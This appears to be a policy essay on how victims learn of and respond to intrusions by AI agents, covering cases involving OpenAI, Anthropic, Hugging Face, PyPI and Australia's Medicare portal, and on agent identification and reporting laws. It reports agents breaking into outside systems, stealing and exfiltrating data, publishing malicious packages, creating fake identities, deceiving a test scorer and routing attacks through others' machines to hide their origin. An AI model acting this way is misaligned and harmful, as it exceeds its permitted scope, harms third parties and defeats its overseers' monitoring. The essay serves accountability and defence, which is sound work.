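When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which one. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model with no safeguards.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July, OpenAI got in touch again about Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own agents, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face added that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used, so its evidence already contained a lead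 to OpenAI.

Hugging Face also had to guess at the agents' purpose, because it could not read their reasoning. It concluded that they had come to steal the solutions to their test, but their reasoning pointed mainly to an interest in the scorer.

The victim's and the developer's accounts also differ on some of the effects. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code. OpenAI says agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, but the proposal was closed and its branch deleted, so the change never became part of the software. Hugging Face may have meant that no such changes remained. A victim can settle questions like this only by comparing its own logs with the agents' transcripts.

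A useful notice would give the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agents came from and every credential they used. It would identify any accounts or programs they left behind and whether their runs had stopped. It also needs to include where stolen data went. In July, agents split an encrypted copy of a private archive into five parts and put them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Someone who found those parts without the transcript might not have known what they were.

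It isn't always obvious who should be notified. News reports first said that the agents had accessed the cloud provider Modal's systems, but Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had broken into a customer's unsecured application running there. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the four services on which its agents had used other people's accounts. The account holders also need to be told, because their credentials were exposed.

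### Victims that noticed nothing

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least 88 days passed before Anthropic first tried to give notice.

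These organisations had less to notice than Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but a single run of Opus 4.7 could break into the real company with basic techniques. An organisation that doesn't detect an intrusion can't revoke credentials or ask anyone to stop, so it depends entirely on the developer's monitoring.

The PyPI registry did better against Mythos 5. Its security systems automatically removed the model's malicious package, without anyone having to work out who had published it or why. This worked because the package was harmful whether a criminal, a researcher or an AI agent had uploaded it. But 15 systems ran the package before PyPI removed it.

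Human review can work in the same way. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code without needing to know that an agent had written it. Automatic checks and careful reviewers protect services that many others rely on, but they can't help a company that leaves its database open to anyone who finds it.

### Eighty-four days to report the Medicare break-in

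On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The prime minister confirmed the break-in publicly that month, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

The government thus heard about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of it at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the intrusion and 10 to 40 days before the government heard. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and OpenAI could have shortened the second just by reporting what it knew sooner.

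OpenAI had moved much faster in July, when it told Hugging Face the same day it found evidence that its agents were involved. That case was easier in one respect, because Hugging Face had already announced an attack and could confirm the link. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have wanted to find out what its agent had done before alarming a government. A developer that reports every suspicious connection will send some false warnings.

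A short preliminary notice avoids most of this conflict, because it lets the victim protect its evidence while the developer investigates. If the portal kept detailed logs for 90 days, its operators would have had six days left on 10 September to save the record of 18 June. A notice on 31 August would have given them 16 days, and one on 1 August would have given them 46.

The case also shows why victims should be wary of a developer's first list of incidents. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had so far found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. That may still be true, because the Medicare intrusion may have been smaller, but a government agency would have been wrong to conclude that there were no other victims.

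### Identifying an agent and reaching its operator

Victims could act sooner if agents carried identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to oversee. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them.

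Websites can use digital signatures to identify an agent's operator. The operator keeps a secret key outside the agent's sandbox, and software there uses it to sign each request the agent sends to a website. The website checks the signature against a public register, which gives the operator's name and an address for urgent stop requests. Each request also includes a number that identifies the run. If the website reports an attack, the operator uses that number to find the run in its activity log, then pauses the run and saves the transcript. The website doesn't need to learn which customer the agent was working for.

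People could misuse the address to halt agents that were doing nothing wrong. To guard against this, the operator could ask the sender to prove that they control the affected website, for example by posting a code on one of its pages. The operator could pause the run while it waits, since a half-hour pause does little harm even if the request turns out to be false.

Agents are harder to trace when they use stolen credentials. If an agent logs in to Hugging Face with a key that a user accidentally exposed, and the only identifier is the one attached to the login, it will identify the user rather than the agent. In July, agents found 14 such credentials in one public dataset, so an investigator relying on logins alone could have suspected up to 14 innocent people.

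A signature that is separate from the login would work better. Hugging Face would receive a request with a customer's login and OpenAI's signature. If the customer had never authorised an OpenAI agent to use the account, the mismatch would be a reason to block the request.

But agents can also hide where their requests come from by sending them through someone else's machine. In July, they used the Modal customer's sandbox as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had signed everything that left its network, requests sent on from that sandbox would have carried no OpenAI signature and would have appeared to come from the customer. To trace them further, Hugging Face needed logs from the sandbox, and it recovered some of them while stopping the attack. If a trail runs through three such machines, and each has an independent 70% chance of having kept usable logs, investigators can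 follow it to the end only about 34% of the time (0.7^3).

Identification also fails when the developer doesn't know that its agents are online. Anthropic thought its exercises had no internet access, so it would have had no reason to set up signatures for requests to outside websites. When a misconfiguration gave the agents access, their requests would probably have been unsigned.

Signatures would be more useful where operators give agents internet access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. Signatures with the same run number could have shown GitHub that one agent was behind all of Mythos 5's fake identities.

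Websites could refuse unsigned requests, but that would also turn away ordinary visitors and a lot of harmless software. They could instead require identification only for riskier actions, such as creating many accounts or publishing a software package. People or agents could still pass themselves off as ordinary users.

Without waiting for a shared system, developers can publish the network addresses their agents use and a contact that staff answer at any hour. A victim that found one of these addresses in its logs would know whom to call. This works only if the agent connects directly and the victim checks its logs.

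### What the reporting laws cover

Three laws deal directly with incidents involving the most advanced AI models. Under all three, reports go to public authorities, and none requires the developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent.

| Law | Main threshold | Deadline and recipient | Does it cover an internal test that harms an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office | Unclear if the model is unreleased |
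| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, but only if the incident is grave enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |

The EU duty has applied since August 2025. A "serious incident" under the Act includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Opus 4.7's theft of hundreds of users' email addresses might fall under the last category, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A break-in that exposed only benchmark solutions would fit the definition less easily.

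The Act is harder to apply to OpenAI's internal research model than to a model already on sale, because it doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as testing done outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about how a system performs. An agent's accidental escape from a simulation doesn't clearly meet that definition, even though the damage is real.

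A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets firmer deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion to Australia at least ten days after learning of it. The code would not have applied to reports to a government outside the EU, but it shows that a shorter deadline is feasible.

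California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was clearly written to cover incidents inside a developer, because a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But its definition of a "critical safety incident" is very narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

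None of the known break-ins came close to those levels. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking but not attempts to deceive OpenAI's scorer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and that their deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

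Victims do have one useful right in California, which is to report a critical safety incident to the same office, as any member of the public can. An organisation that knows an AI model has harmed it therefore doesn't have to wait for the developer to report the incident, though this does little for organisations that haven't noticed the harm.

New York's law applies from 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's but has a much shorter reporting deadline. That deadline helps only with incidents the law covers, so a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal could still go unreported. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

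Data protection law comes closer to protecting the people affected, but it places the duty on a different organisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to individuals is high, it must tell them as well. When an agent breaks into a company's database, these duties fall on the company. If the company hasn't noticed the breach, the 72 hours don't begin until someone tells it, and it can't warn its customers before then.

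Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to notify any outside organisation their agents have entered without permission, however small the damage. The duty would begin when the developer had reasonable grounds to believe the intrusion had happened, and would apply to internal tests as well as released products. Anthropic sent notices within three days of identifying its incidents, over a weekend, so a 72-hour deadline seems achievable.

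### Who may press the stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Security testing isn't in itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rule would probably not have covered the agents in these cases. The rule also gives the stop button to the organisation using the system, so Hugging Face would have had no right to press it or to make OpenAI press it. A third party that wants an agent halted must persuade its operator or go to court.

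Courts may later award compensation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers after a student released it as an experiment in 1988.

The comparison with Robert Morris is weaker on intent. The law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines and released it himself, and an appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to cause damage. OpenAI told its agents to attack an assigned target, but it did not choose Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show that the company intended the unauthorised access, and an agent's reasoning may not count as its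 developer's intent.

Victims can also sue under the same law if their losses reach $5,000, but they face the same problem with intent. A negligence claim may suit these cases better, because it would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. OpenAI let its June run continue after an alert and restarted testing within days of an outage its agents had caused, which would help a claimant argue that it did not take reasonable care.

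Such a claim would depend on records the developer holds. Several US state attorneys have subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and asked it to preserve its records, according to *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, an ITWeb article from the security company Arctic Wolf.
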